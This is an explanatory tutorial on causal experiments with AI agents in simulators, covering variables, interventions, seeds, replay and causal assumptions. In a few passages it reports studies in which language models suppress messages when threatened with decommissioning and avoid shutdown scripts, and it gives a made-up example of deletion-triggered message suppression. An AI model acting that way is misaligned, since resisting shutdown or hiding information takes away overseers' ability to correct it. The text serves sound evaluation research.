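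A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. It would produce one number for whichever drug the researchers used, and the data would not show that another drug could have had a very different effect. Spirtes and Scheines say that, without further information, the most informative answer is both values.

In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a risk of 0.3. Total cholesterol is then a perfectly good variable for predicting heart disease. It is still a bad one for predicting another disease in the model, which depends only on HDL. So whether a summary variable is safe to use depends on the effect that the analyst wants to explain. (Causal abstraction, which a later section covers, turns this into a formal test.)

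The same problem arises when researchers write "a threat" into a language model's prompt. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 language models in 11 simulated work environments and measured how often they did things people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. One variable, whether the AI faced a threat, had the values "replacement", "other" and "none". For "replacement", the model could read documents about its own decommissioning. "Other" covered both milder threats, such as restrictions on the model's capabilities, and threats to a different AI. The wording also varied between environments.

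In a made-up example, a model suppresses a message in 30% of runs when it reads that it will be deleted, and in 4% when it reads that another AI will be deleted. If an experiment uses the two texts equally often, the measured rate for "a threat is present" will be 17%, which is wrong for both. Randomising whether a threat is present doesn't help, because what counts as a threat is still ambiguous.

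Järviniemi and colleagues found that threats had less consistent effects than goals. Giving a model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and those of the humans, changed its behaviour in the expected direction in 92% of the cases with a large effect. Threats may have been less consistent partly because "other" is vague, but the models could also differ in how they respond to threats.

Another instruction in the same prompt can matter just as much. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models learned partway through a task that requesting the next question would trigger a shutdown script. When the user's prompt also told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate at which they avoided shutdown fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. "The model knows it will be shut down" is therefore too vague to be a variable unless the analyst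 specifies the rest of the prompt. The simplest remedy is to treat each wording as a separate value, but the analyst can instead draw the wording at random from a fixed list and report how much the effect varies across it.

### Summarising a long rollout

The network of world states, observations, memories and actions has 200 variables for a rollout of 50 steps. The analyst reduces these to a small set, like the three variables in the lava model, by computing coarse features, such as "the agent takes a detour", from the recorded steps.

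A coarse variable hides any differences among cases that share a value. In one of their gridworlds, Déletang and colleagues put a reward somewhere in a square room and recorded only which quarter of the room it was in. An agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter collected 98.6% of the rewards there, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The northern figure could mean that the agent collects the reward about a quarter of the time on every northern tile, or that it always collects it on about a quarter of those tiles and never on the rest. Only a finer variable could distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers suggest trying one.

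Setting a coarse feature can also be ambiguous. To make an agent take the left path, an analyst can block the right path with a wall, overwrite the agent's moves, or move the agent further along the left path. The agent may change its plans if it sees the wall, but it may still be trying to go right if the analyst overwrites its moves.

The analyst and the agent may be measuring different things. A commenter on the introduction by Hammond and colleagues imagines a sprinkler with a sensor that turns it on when a violet cube is on the lawn. Someone puts out a cube covered in a fine mix of red and blue paint, which looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. The reply is that the person and the sensor are using different variables, and that every variable needs well-defined ways to observe it and to set it. Similarly, "lava nearby", computed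 from the full map, is a different variable from "lava in the agent's field of view".

Hand-picked features keep explanations in everyday words, but an analyst who never noticed the floor of the maze would have no variable for it. A program could instead learn features from the rollouts, for instance by training a neural network to compress each rollout into a few numbers. One of those numbers might well track the floor, but it could be hard to find out what each number represents. Many different mazes could also produce the same value, so setting that value would be as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol.

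Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems*, favour designing the graph by hand for robots and self-driving cars, because engineers already understand the physics, control systems and planning. They argue that neural methods for learning causal models can at best support explanations in terms of Granger causality, which roughly means that one series of measurements helps to predict another. The argument for designing the graph by hand is good for the environment and for software that engineers build from known parts, but much weaker for a trained policy, whose mechanisms nobody designed. For a trained policy, learned features may be most useful for suggesting what to look at. The analyst can then define a variable that has a clear way of being set.

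### Removing feedback loops

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and start a forest fire. With one variable F for "there is a fire" and one variable C for "he goes camping", the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C. These have no solution, because F would have to equal 1 − F.

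Giving F three values (no fire, fire in May, fire in June) makes the equations solvable, but they then predict that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. The solution is to use a separate variable for each month:

- C = 1 − F₁
- F₂ = C × (1 − F₁)

Now only a fire in May can change his plans. The network of an agent and its environment also avoids loops by using a separate copy of each variable for every step.

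Howard and Kunze distinguish three ways of drawing such a system. A *summary graph* has one node per variable and ignores time, so for an agent it contains the loop world → observation → memory → action → world. A *full time graph* has a node for every variable at every step, which makes 200 nodes for the 50-step rollout. A *window graph* covers one step more than the longest delay between a cause and its direct effect. In the agent's network, no arrow spans more than one step, so the window graph needs only two steps, or eight nodes.

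The window graph works only if the same arrows hold at every step, which is called *causal stationarity*. A lever that stops working after step ten would violate it, unless the model included the lever's condition as a variable. To calculate anything, the analyst has to unroll the window over the whole run and make another copy for every alternative branch. Howard and Kunze avoid this copying by keeping one node per variable and adding special nodes that look up a value from the previous step. A car's speed, for example, is its previous speed plus its acceleration times the length of the step.

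### What a missing arrow means

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the definition of an arrow into a procedure. An arrow goes from W to V if changing only W changes the distribution of V under at least one setting of the other variables. The analyst tests these settings one at a time until the distribution changes or no settings are left.

With ten yes-or-no variables, one successful experiment is enough to justify an arrow. To rule out an arrow from W, the analyst has to try both values of W in all 2⁸ = 256 settings of the other eight variables, and there are 90 possible arrows to check. (Faster procedures for learning a graph from data usually need stronger assumptions.) An analyst who is unsure should therefore draw the arrow, although each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of cases to estimate in the probability table.

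Missing arrows also make a graph easy to refute. In another maze by Déletang and colleagues, the agent sees a sand or grass tile at the start of a corridor, which indicates which way to turn at the far end. F is the tile, P is the side of the corridor the agent walks along, and T is where it finishes. The graph F → P → T, with no arrow from F to T, means that the agent's position is its only record of the tile. If so, the agent should turn the wrong way when the analyst pushes it to the opposite wall. If it still turns the right way, the graph is wrong. A graph that also had an arrow from F to T could fit either result.

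Leaving a common cause out of the graph means assuming there is none, which is another strong claim. Spirtes and Scheines point out that if two linearly related variables may share a hidden cause, any correlation between them is compatible with any effect of one on the other.

### Goals as variables

Analysts often want to explain a choice by what the agent prefers. They can vary that preference by training agents differently, but not by editing a maze. To study an agent that might prefer red or green pills, Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with rewards for red pills and another with rewards for green, and used "type of agent" as a variable.

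The researchers set the training reward, which may differ from the goal an agent learns. In the T-shaped maze, both agents had trained with a reward for reaching the pill, but one had learned to follow the floor. A variable called "loves pills", filled in from the training reward, would have been wrong for that agent. The analyst has to check that each agent pursues the goal it is labeled with, for instance by moving the pill. Writing a goal into a language model's prompt, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, takes much less work than training, but the model may not adopt that goal either.

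Kenton and colleagues propose a test for whether a system has goals. They count it as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, but a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

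p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

To represent adaptation, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on its parents. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes p and q and sees whether the decision rule changes:

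| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left |

A mouse that wants the cheese adapts to both p and q, so the graph has arrows from both mechanisms to its decision rule. The experimenter then checks which variable the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it stands, it stops adapting to p, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse adapts to q even though nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so the algorithm labels the cheese as the mouse's utility. The algorithm also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effect on where it ends up.

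The test requires the mouse to find out about each change and have time to adjust. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the ice or the cheese in every trial of a long series and measuring the decision rule once learning has settled. A frozen model cannot adjust, because its weights stay the same whatever happens to the ice. A trained policy is therefore generally not an agent by this definition, although the training process that produced it is. An analyst would have to retrain the model for every row of the table, which is impossible with only the finished weights. The proof that the algorithm recovers the right graph also assumes that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of its parents.

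Some frozen models can still adapt within a run, because they have a memory or can read a description of what has changed. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test, varying whether a forbidden action would achieve its purpose. For example, a model could withhold an email from someone who was due to meet the user later that day anyway. These variations made little difference to the models' behaviour, which is some evidence that the likely consequences did not drive it. But the researchers do not know whether the models noticed, since these cues were subtler than the threats and goal conflicts.

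*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test's result depends on how the analyst draws the model. The mouse counts as an agent when the graph includes mechanism variables but not when it leaves them out, although the situation is essentially the same. The paper also objects to assuming that some variables are utilities and to giving a yes-or-no answer. It proposes a continuous score, defined on an ordinary causal Bayesian network, that measures how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. This score doesn't require retraining, so it suits a frozen model better. However, Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier measure for looking only at what a system actually does, which could make the rock in the pipe count as an agent. A score based on prediction may have the same weakness.

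## Running the experiment in a simulator

A causal graph does not contain probabilities by itself, so the analyst gets them by running the agent many times, deliberately changing something in some of the runs, and counting the outcomes.

### The procedure, from exploring to checking

In the corridor maze from the previous section, a grass tile at the start of the corridor means the reward is at the left end of the maze, and a sand tile means it is at the right end. The agent sees only one tile around its body, so it loses sight of the starting tile long before it has to turn.

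Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in this maze. One has an LSTM layer, a part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. The other has no memory, so each of its moves depends only on what it can see at that moment. Both nearly always find the reward, and the analyst wants to know how. The steps are:

1. Explore. The analyst watches some rollouts and notices that the agents keep to the left of the corridor after grass and to the right after sand.
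2. Fix the hypothesis, along with a result that would refute it. Here, as in the previous section, the hypothesis is that position is the agent's only record of the tile, and a pushed agent that still turns the right way would refute it.
3. Choose what to set. Changing the tile would be no use, because both the agent's position and any memory it has depend on the tile. The analyst has to change the position alone.
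4. Randomise. In each rollout, a virtual coin toss decides whether the analyst will intervene.
5. Branch the run. After three steps, if the coin came up heads, the analyst pushes the agent to the opposite wall.
6. Continue. The agent runs to the end without further interference.
7. Count how often the agent reaches each end, separately for each tile and for pushed and unpushed runs.
8. Estimate the probabilities from the counts.
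9. Check the finished model's predictions against fresh runs.

The analyst does not count the exploratory rollouts as evidence. She chose the hypothesis because it fitted them, so they would support it even if it were false. Tossing a coin to decide which agents to push keeps the pushed and unpushed runs comparable, as it did in the T-shaped maze. If she chose by hand, she might mostly push agents that were already straying from their wall.

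The results were:

| Tile | What the analyst does | Correct end, agent with memory | Correct end, agent without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Nothing | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand | Nothing | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass | Pushes the agent to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand | Pushes the agent to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

After a push, the agent with memory still gets to the reward. The other agent almost always finishes at the wrong end, because it had been using the wall to keep track of which way to go.

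Ordinary recordings could not have shown this, because they contain hardly any runs with the agent on the wrong side. After a grass tile, the agent without memory is in the left half of the corridor with probability 0.991.

### Changes at the start, in mid-run, and ones the system would never make

When the analyst changes the start state, for example by moving a pill, the agent's observations are consistent from its first step. If the environment sometimes produces exactly that start state by itself, the analyst can reuse ordinary rollouts that began there as valid samples. The whole state has to match, not just the pill's position.

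A change made mid-run is different because the agent's memory already holds observations from before the change. This is why the push could separate memory from position. After the push, the agent stood where it would normally stand after seeing sand, but any memory it had was still of grass. If an analyst moves a pill that the agent has already seen, the result depends partly on whether the agent looks again.

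The system would never make some changes by itself, such as adding a lava tile next to the agent. No ordinary rollout includes such a *forced transition*, so Déletang and colleagues start new rollouts from the state just after the change and estimate the probabilities on that branch separately. It would be a mistake to use rollouts in which the lava was there from the beginning, because the agent may have seen it from a distance and planned around it.

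### Moving the reward around a room

The experiment in the pick-up room, whose results illustrated coarse variables in the previous section, only requires changing the start state. The researchers trained one agent with rewards only in the south and another with rewards anywhere in the room. The usual test puts the reward in the south, so both agents do well on it. For the experiment, the researchers ran 1,000 rollouts per agent. In each, they drew a start state from the usual test, moved the reward to an arbitrary place, and recorded whether the agent collected it.

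| Where the reward is | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Moved to the north | 0.985 | 0.230 |
| Moved to the east | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| Moved to the west | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| Moved within the south | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Running a million rollouts of the usual test would not have revealed the 0.230. Placing the reward at random and reporting one average would have been better but still not very informative, because the average doesn't show where the agent fails. If the four quarters are the same size, the southern agent's average is about 0.61.

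Déletang and colleagues observe that performance falls with distance from the southern quarter, and suggest that the agent has partly generalised from the places it trained on. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the east and west quarters should be equally far from the south, and the agent collects 71% of the rewards in one and 51% in the other. If each quarter got about 250 of the 1,000 rollouts, the margin of error on each figure is about six percentage points, so the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

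### From counts to probabilities

The researchers estimated their probabilities with a *flat Dirichlet prior*, which treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely before the first run. In practice, this means adding one imaginary run for each possible outcome. If there are k possible outcomes and outcome i occurs nᵢ times in n runs, its estimated probability is

(nᵢ + 1) / (n + k)

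With two outcomes and n runs that all agree, this becomes (n + 1) / (n + 2). For 250 runs, it is 251/252, or 0.996.

The value 0.996 appears in every row for the agent with memory in the corridor maze, and throughout the results for the T-shaped maze. It is almost certainly the highest possible estimate, produced when an outcome occurred in every run. A thousand rollouts divided between two tiles, with and without a push, give about 250 runs per group, and any group size from 221 to 283 would produce a maximum that rounds to 0.996. The other figures can then be converted to counts too. The agent without memory reached the correct end in 0 of about 250 runs after one kind of push (1/252 = 0.004) and in about 26 after the other (27/252 = 0.107).

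The imaginary runs make little difference when there are hundreds of real ones, but they dominate when there are very few. Three unanimous runs give 4/5 = 0.8, and a branch with no runs gives 1/2, exactly what an agent choosing at random would give. The causal reasoning engine will use this 0.5 like any other number, so it is a good idea to print the number of runs next to every estimate.

### How many runs are enough

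Déletang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They acknowledge that, with limited samples, this could lead an analyst to underestimate the probability of failure, and they leave a systematic treatment to future work. Calculating a confidence interval is short work in the most important case, where the agent has not failed yet.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

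(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Runs, all successful | Estimated failure rate (flat prior) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| 250 | 0.40% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.033% | 0.10% |

So an agent with a score of 0.996 may well fail in one run out of a hundred. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the analyst needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 runs without a failure. If exactly one run fails, the same bound requires about 4,740 runs. The analyst should choose the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the bound looks good enough will too often produce a bound that is too low.

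The runs also have to be independent. Repeating a rollout with the same seed produces a copy, so 3,000 copies of one success count as only one success. The bound covers only the situations that the runs came from. An agent could succeed in all 3,000 runs with the reward in the south and still fail 77% of the time when it is in the north.

### Checking the model against fresh runs

A model will usually fit the runs that supplied its probabilities, so checking it requires new seeds and preferably a prediction that doesn't just repeat one of the counts. In the corridor maze, the graph for the agent without memory is F → P → T (tile, position, final end). The graph predicts that an agent that walked to the right half of the corridor after sand is as likely to finish at a given end as one that was shoved there after grass.

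The published figures don't quite support this. After sand and no push, the agent is in the right half with probability 0.985 and finishes on the left with probability 0.023. So when it is in the right half, it finishes on the left at most 0.023 / 0.985 ≈ 2.3% of the time. After a push to the right, it finishes on the left 10.7% of the time. With about 250 runs, the margin of error is around four percentage points, so the difference isn't due to chance.

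The agent has no memory, so the tile cannot be affecting it by another route. The problem is more likely the position variable, which records only the left or right half. The push may have put some agents on tiles they would not have walked to, perhaps too far from the wall to see it. An analyst could record the exact tile and rerun the experiment, or add a sham push that moves the agent and immediately puts it back.

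### Restoring a saved run

To branch a run partway through, the simulator has to save its state and restore it later. If restoring the state changes the run, the analyst may mistake that change for an effect of the intervention.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured how often this happens. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for language-model agents. A fixed script made the tool calls in place of a language model, and each call failed at random with a probability of 5% or 20%. They saved 24 states partway through a run, restored copies of each, and confirmed that the copies were identical using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the saved data. Then they let the runs continue and compared every tool call.

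| Comparison | States that differed (5% failures) | States that differed (20% failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after also restoring the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved data did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. If the live run had used twelve numbers by the time of the save, it would continue with the thirteenth, while every restored copy would start again from the first. The copies all had the same error, so they agreed perfectly. Comparing copies with one another is therefore a poor test, and so is comparing hashes, because a hash covers only the saved data. Comparing a copy with the live run reveals the error, as does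 comparing it with a state rebuilt by replaying all the recorded steps from the beginning. The rebuilt state matched the live run in all 24 states.

A real program reads its random numbers one after another and has to save its place in the sequence. The equations in Déletang and colleagues' method avoid this by giving every step access to the whole seed.

A snapshot can miss more than random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp first copied saved database files back into place in AppWorld, another test environment, the restore had no effect because the program kept using the version in its own memory. It gave no error message. Tools that act on the real world are a harder problem, because a simulator can't undo actions such as sending an email.

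The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried each failed call until it worked. An analyst who looked only at final grades would have concluded that the restored runs were perfect. Missing the differences between runs might not matter for some questions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change what a language model does. A model that reads an unexpected error message may well do something other than retry the call.

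### Using the same seed on both branches

Once restoring works, the analyst can continue the same run twice, with and without the change, using the same random numbers. Simulation researchers call this *common random numbers*. It reduces the number of runs needed because much of the random variation affects both continuations alike and cancels out when they are compared.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time normally and 80% of the time after a push. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25 per pair of runs. If the paired runs share random numbers, and every run that fails normally also fails after the push, the difference is −1 in 10% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The analyst then needs only about a third as many pairs for the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations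 using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some health simulations.

But using the same seed does not guarantee that each event gets the same random number in both runs. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. The program uses its first random number to decide whether person 1 gets infected. If so, it uses the second for the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 gets infected. In another run, the researcher vaccinates person 1, who stays healthy. The program skips the incubation time and uses the second number for person 2, who may then get infected in one run but not the other. The code has made person 2's infection depend on person 1's, although the causal graph has no arrow between them.

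The same thing can happen in the lava room. In the first section, the agent went left at a fork because its random draw was 0.31. If adding a lava tile makes the program use an extra random number before the fork, the draw there might be 0.84, and the agent would go right. The analyst would then attribute the change to the lava, when it came from the shift in random numbers. So an analyst can answer a counterfactual question by restarting with the same seed only if each event keeps the same random number.

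As a remedy, Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", rather than taking the next one in the sequence. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. If a detour brings the agent to the fork at step 14 instead of step 10, its draw could be labelled "step 14" or "first choice at the fork", and the two labels may lead to different answers. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling decision that software cannot make.

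One quick check is a placebo, a change that uses up an extra random number but should have no other effect. If the two branches differ, the random numbers have shifted. This shift doesn't affect averages over many seeds, since each branch still has the right distribution of outcomes.

### Why a hosted language model may not replay

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

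A language model often doesn't produce the same text when the same prompt is run again, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman on a Qwen model at that setting produced 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

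The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of its additions. The final digits of the model's probabilities therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is more probable, and everything after that token may be different, possibly including which tools an agent calls.

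Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found such a near-tie between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" led 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which fell to zero when they used 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

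*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as common, and the companies' documentation guarantees little. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, setting a seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, which may change when OpenAI changes its systems. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even with the same seed and system version label, and that longer answers generally vary more. Anthropic notes that outputs are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

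An analyst who runs the model on their own server can avoid most of this. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affects them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used server program. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes a simpler approach and finds that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. In a very small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own server reproduced all 34 calls, while a hosted model given the same seed reproduced none of four.

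### When matching distributions are enough

Many experiments don't need exact replay. In the corridor maze, the question was how often a pushed agent reaches the correct end, so the restored runs only have to succeed as often as continuations of the live run would. Each restored run should get a new seed. Exact replay matters for questions about a single run, such as whether the agent would have reached the reward in that run without the push.

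With a hosted model, the analyst can still reproduce everything up to the branch point. Shah records each of the model's outputs and feeds the recordings back in, so the model doesn't have to produce them again. From the branch onwards, the model runs live, and the analyst repeats the continuation many times and reports a rate with an interval. (Shah uses these rates to find the step responsible for a failure.)

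The experiment also needs an unedited control, in which the analyst restores the state, changes nothing and checks that the outcomes match those of the live runs. Each saved state has only one live continuation, so the comparison has to pool many states. Showing that two rates are close also takes many runs. If both rates are near 50%, narrowing the margin of error on the difference to five percentage points requires about 770 independent runs on each side. Finding no significant difference with only 24 is very weak evidence that the rates match.

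Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that every study of this kind state which sort of match it needs and report the measured agreement. They looked at several recent methods for restarting language-model agents partway through a task, including Shah's, and found no published agreement figure for any of them.

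## The assumptions that turn experimental data into a causal explanation

In the corridor maze, the agent without memory almost never reached the correct end after the analyst pushed it. The explanation "this agent uses the wall to keep track of the tile" follows from that result only if several assumptions hold. For example, the push must have changed only the agent's position. Most of these assumptions are much easier to satisfy in a simulator than in a hospital, but they can still fail, usually without an error message.

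### Independent assignment

The value that the analyst gives a variable must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. If X is the assigned value and U stands for all the other influences (the start state, the agent's memory, every random draw still to come), the requirement is

P(X = x | U = u) = P(X = x) for every u

A virtual coin toss normally takes care of this, but it is also a pseudo-random number and can coincide with one that the agent uses. The lava agent takes a detour if its random draw is below 0.9 when there is lava, or below 0.2 when there is none. Suppose the analyst adds lava whenever her own draw is below 0.5, and her script and the agent's program both start from seed 42 and get the same number. Every run with lava then has a draw below 0.5, and every run without lava has a draw of 0.5 or more, so the experiment gives detour rates of 100% with lava and 0% without,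 when the true rates are 90% and 20%.

The usual check on randomisation is to compare the two groups on things recorded before the intervention, such as the agent's starting position. That check would find nothing wrong here, because the runs look alike until the agent draws its number. The only sign of the problem is a result that looks too clean. The analyst should give the coin toss its own generator and seed, then repeat the experiment with a new coin seed and the same agent seeds to check that the effect stays about the same.

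Losing runs after the coin toss can also undo the random assignment. If the simulator discards runs that take more than 50 steps, and pushed agents that get lost take longer, the pushed runs that remain will be mostly successes. The group sizes may reveal the loss, because in 1,000 fair tosses the number of heads falls outside the range from 469 to 531 only about 5% of the time. It is safer to keep every run in its assigned group and count a crash or timeout as a separate outcome.

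### Changing only what the intervention names

Pushing the agent to the right wall should affect where it finishes only by changing its position. If the push also uses up a time step or resets the agent's memory, the experiment measures the combined effect of these changes. In a simulator, the analyst can compare the states saved just before and after the push and list every field that differs. The sham push from the previous section detects side effects that this list could miss.

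With a hosted language model, editing the prompt can change which model answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps automatically passed flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in place of Claude Fable 5. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8.

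An analyst who adds a passage about hacking to half of her prompts could therefore compare two different models and attribute the difference to the passage. Deleting the flagged runs doesn't solve this, because it removes runs from only one of the groups. If every prompt has two versions, with and without the passage, she can delete both whenever either is flagged. The result then applies only to prompts that pass the filter. She should also record which model answered each prompt, and try a control passage of the same length on a harmless subject.

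### Modularity

Setting one variable must leave the mechanisms of all the others unchanged. The truncated factorisation depends on this, because it deletes one probability table and reuses the rest. Bareinboim and colleagues treat any reinforcement-learning agent's environment as a collection of "autonomous mechanisms". Ordinary program code meets this assumption, and so does a trained policy while its weights stay fixed.

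The assumption fails if the agent keeps learning during the test. Suppose someone left training switched on, and the corridor agent reaches the correct end after 5% of the first hundred pushes but 60% of the last hundred. An average over the whole experiment would not describe the agent at any particular time. When this happens, the measured effect drifts with the order of the runs. To check for it, the analyst can compare a hash of the weights before and after the experiment, and repeat the first batch of runs at the end.

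A language model with frozen weights can still adapt within a run by reading what has happened so far. Whether this violates modularity depends on the variables in the causal model. In the full network of world states, observations, memories and actions, a push leads to a different memory, but the table that maps memories to actions stays the same. The small model of tile, position and final end has no memory variable, so its table for the final end changes if an agent learns from a first push to watch out for a second. The analyst can avoid this by intervening only once per run or by adding the number of earlier pushes to the model.

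The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example changes its decision rule when the floor becomes icier, which also violates modularity in a model without mechanism variables. Their test for agency is based on this kind of adaptation, so modularity is least safe to assume for agents, the systems an analyst most wants to explain.

### No influence between rollouts

The outcome of a run must not depend on what the analyst assigned in other runs. Statisticians call this *no interference*. Starting every run in a fresh process with its own copy of the files normally ensures it. The assumption can fail if agents write notes, use a shared database or have long-term memory, or if a cache returns the result of a tool call from an earlier run.

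Take the made-up model from the section on variables, which suppresses a message in 30% of runs when it reads that it will be deleted, and in 4% of runs otherwise. Suppose it also writes a warning about the deletion to a notes file, and half of the runs without the threat open that file and behave as if they had read the threat themselves. The rate in the group without the threat rises to

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%

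and the measured effect falls from 26 percentage points to 13. Making the experiment larger would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

When runs affect one another, a run's outcome depends on what came before it. To check for this, the analyst can split the runs without the threat by whether the preceding run had one, and compare their outcomes. She can also change the share of runs that get the threat from a half to a tenth. If the rates in either group change, the runs are affecting one another.

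### The causal Markov condition

The *causal Markov condition* is the assumption that, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from any other variable in the model except its effects. This assumption lets us multiply the probability tables together. It holds automatically in a structural causal model whose noise terms are independent.

The condition is fairly safe to assume for the full step-by-step network of a program. Déletang and colleagues feed the same seed into every function, which is fine as long as each function gets a different random number from it. Two functions that used the same number would vary together even with no arrow between them. The condition may fail in a small model that an analyst draws by hand, because a coarse variable can discard information that matters later.

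In the model L → D → T, 80% of runs with a detour last more than ten steps. Suppose that detours come in two kinds. The agent goes a long way around when there is lava, and otherwise just wanders a little. Among runs with a detour, 90% are long when there is lava and 50% are long when there isn't. Lava is present in 75% of runs with a detour, so the average is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

and the table looks right. If the analyst now forces the agent to take its usual kind of detour in every run, lava is present in only 40% of them, and the share of long runs is

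0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The model still predicts 0.80. The analyst could have seen the error in the original data, because among runs with a detour, run length still depended on lava. So for every missing arrow, she should check that the two variables are unrelated once she holds the direct causes fixed. Here she could repair the model by splitting the detour variable into short and long detours.

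### Faithfulness, and effects that cancel

Researchers often draw the graph with software such as the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent in the data and removes the arrows between them. Such programs assume that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from coincidence. This assumption, called *faithfulness*, is the converse of the causal Markov condition.

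Two effects that cancel violate it. Suppose that lava makes the agent take more detours, as before, but also makes it hurry, with these made-up figures:

| | Share of runs with a detour | Long runs, with a detour | Long runs, without a detour | Long runs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 90% | 26% | 6% | 0.9 × 26% + 0.1 × 6% = 24% |
| No lava | 20% | 80% | 10% | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% |

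Lava (L) affects the length of a run (T) in two ways, yet 24% of runs are long with or without it. The PC algorithm would find that L and T are independent overall but related among runs with the same value of the detour variable (D). Because this pattern indicates a collider, the algorithm would output L → D ← T, a graph in which the length of the run causes the detour.

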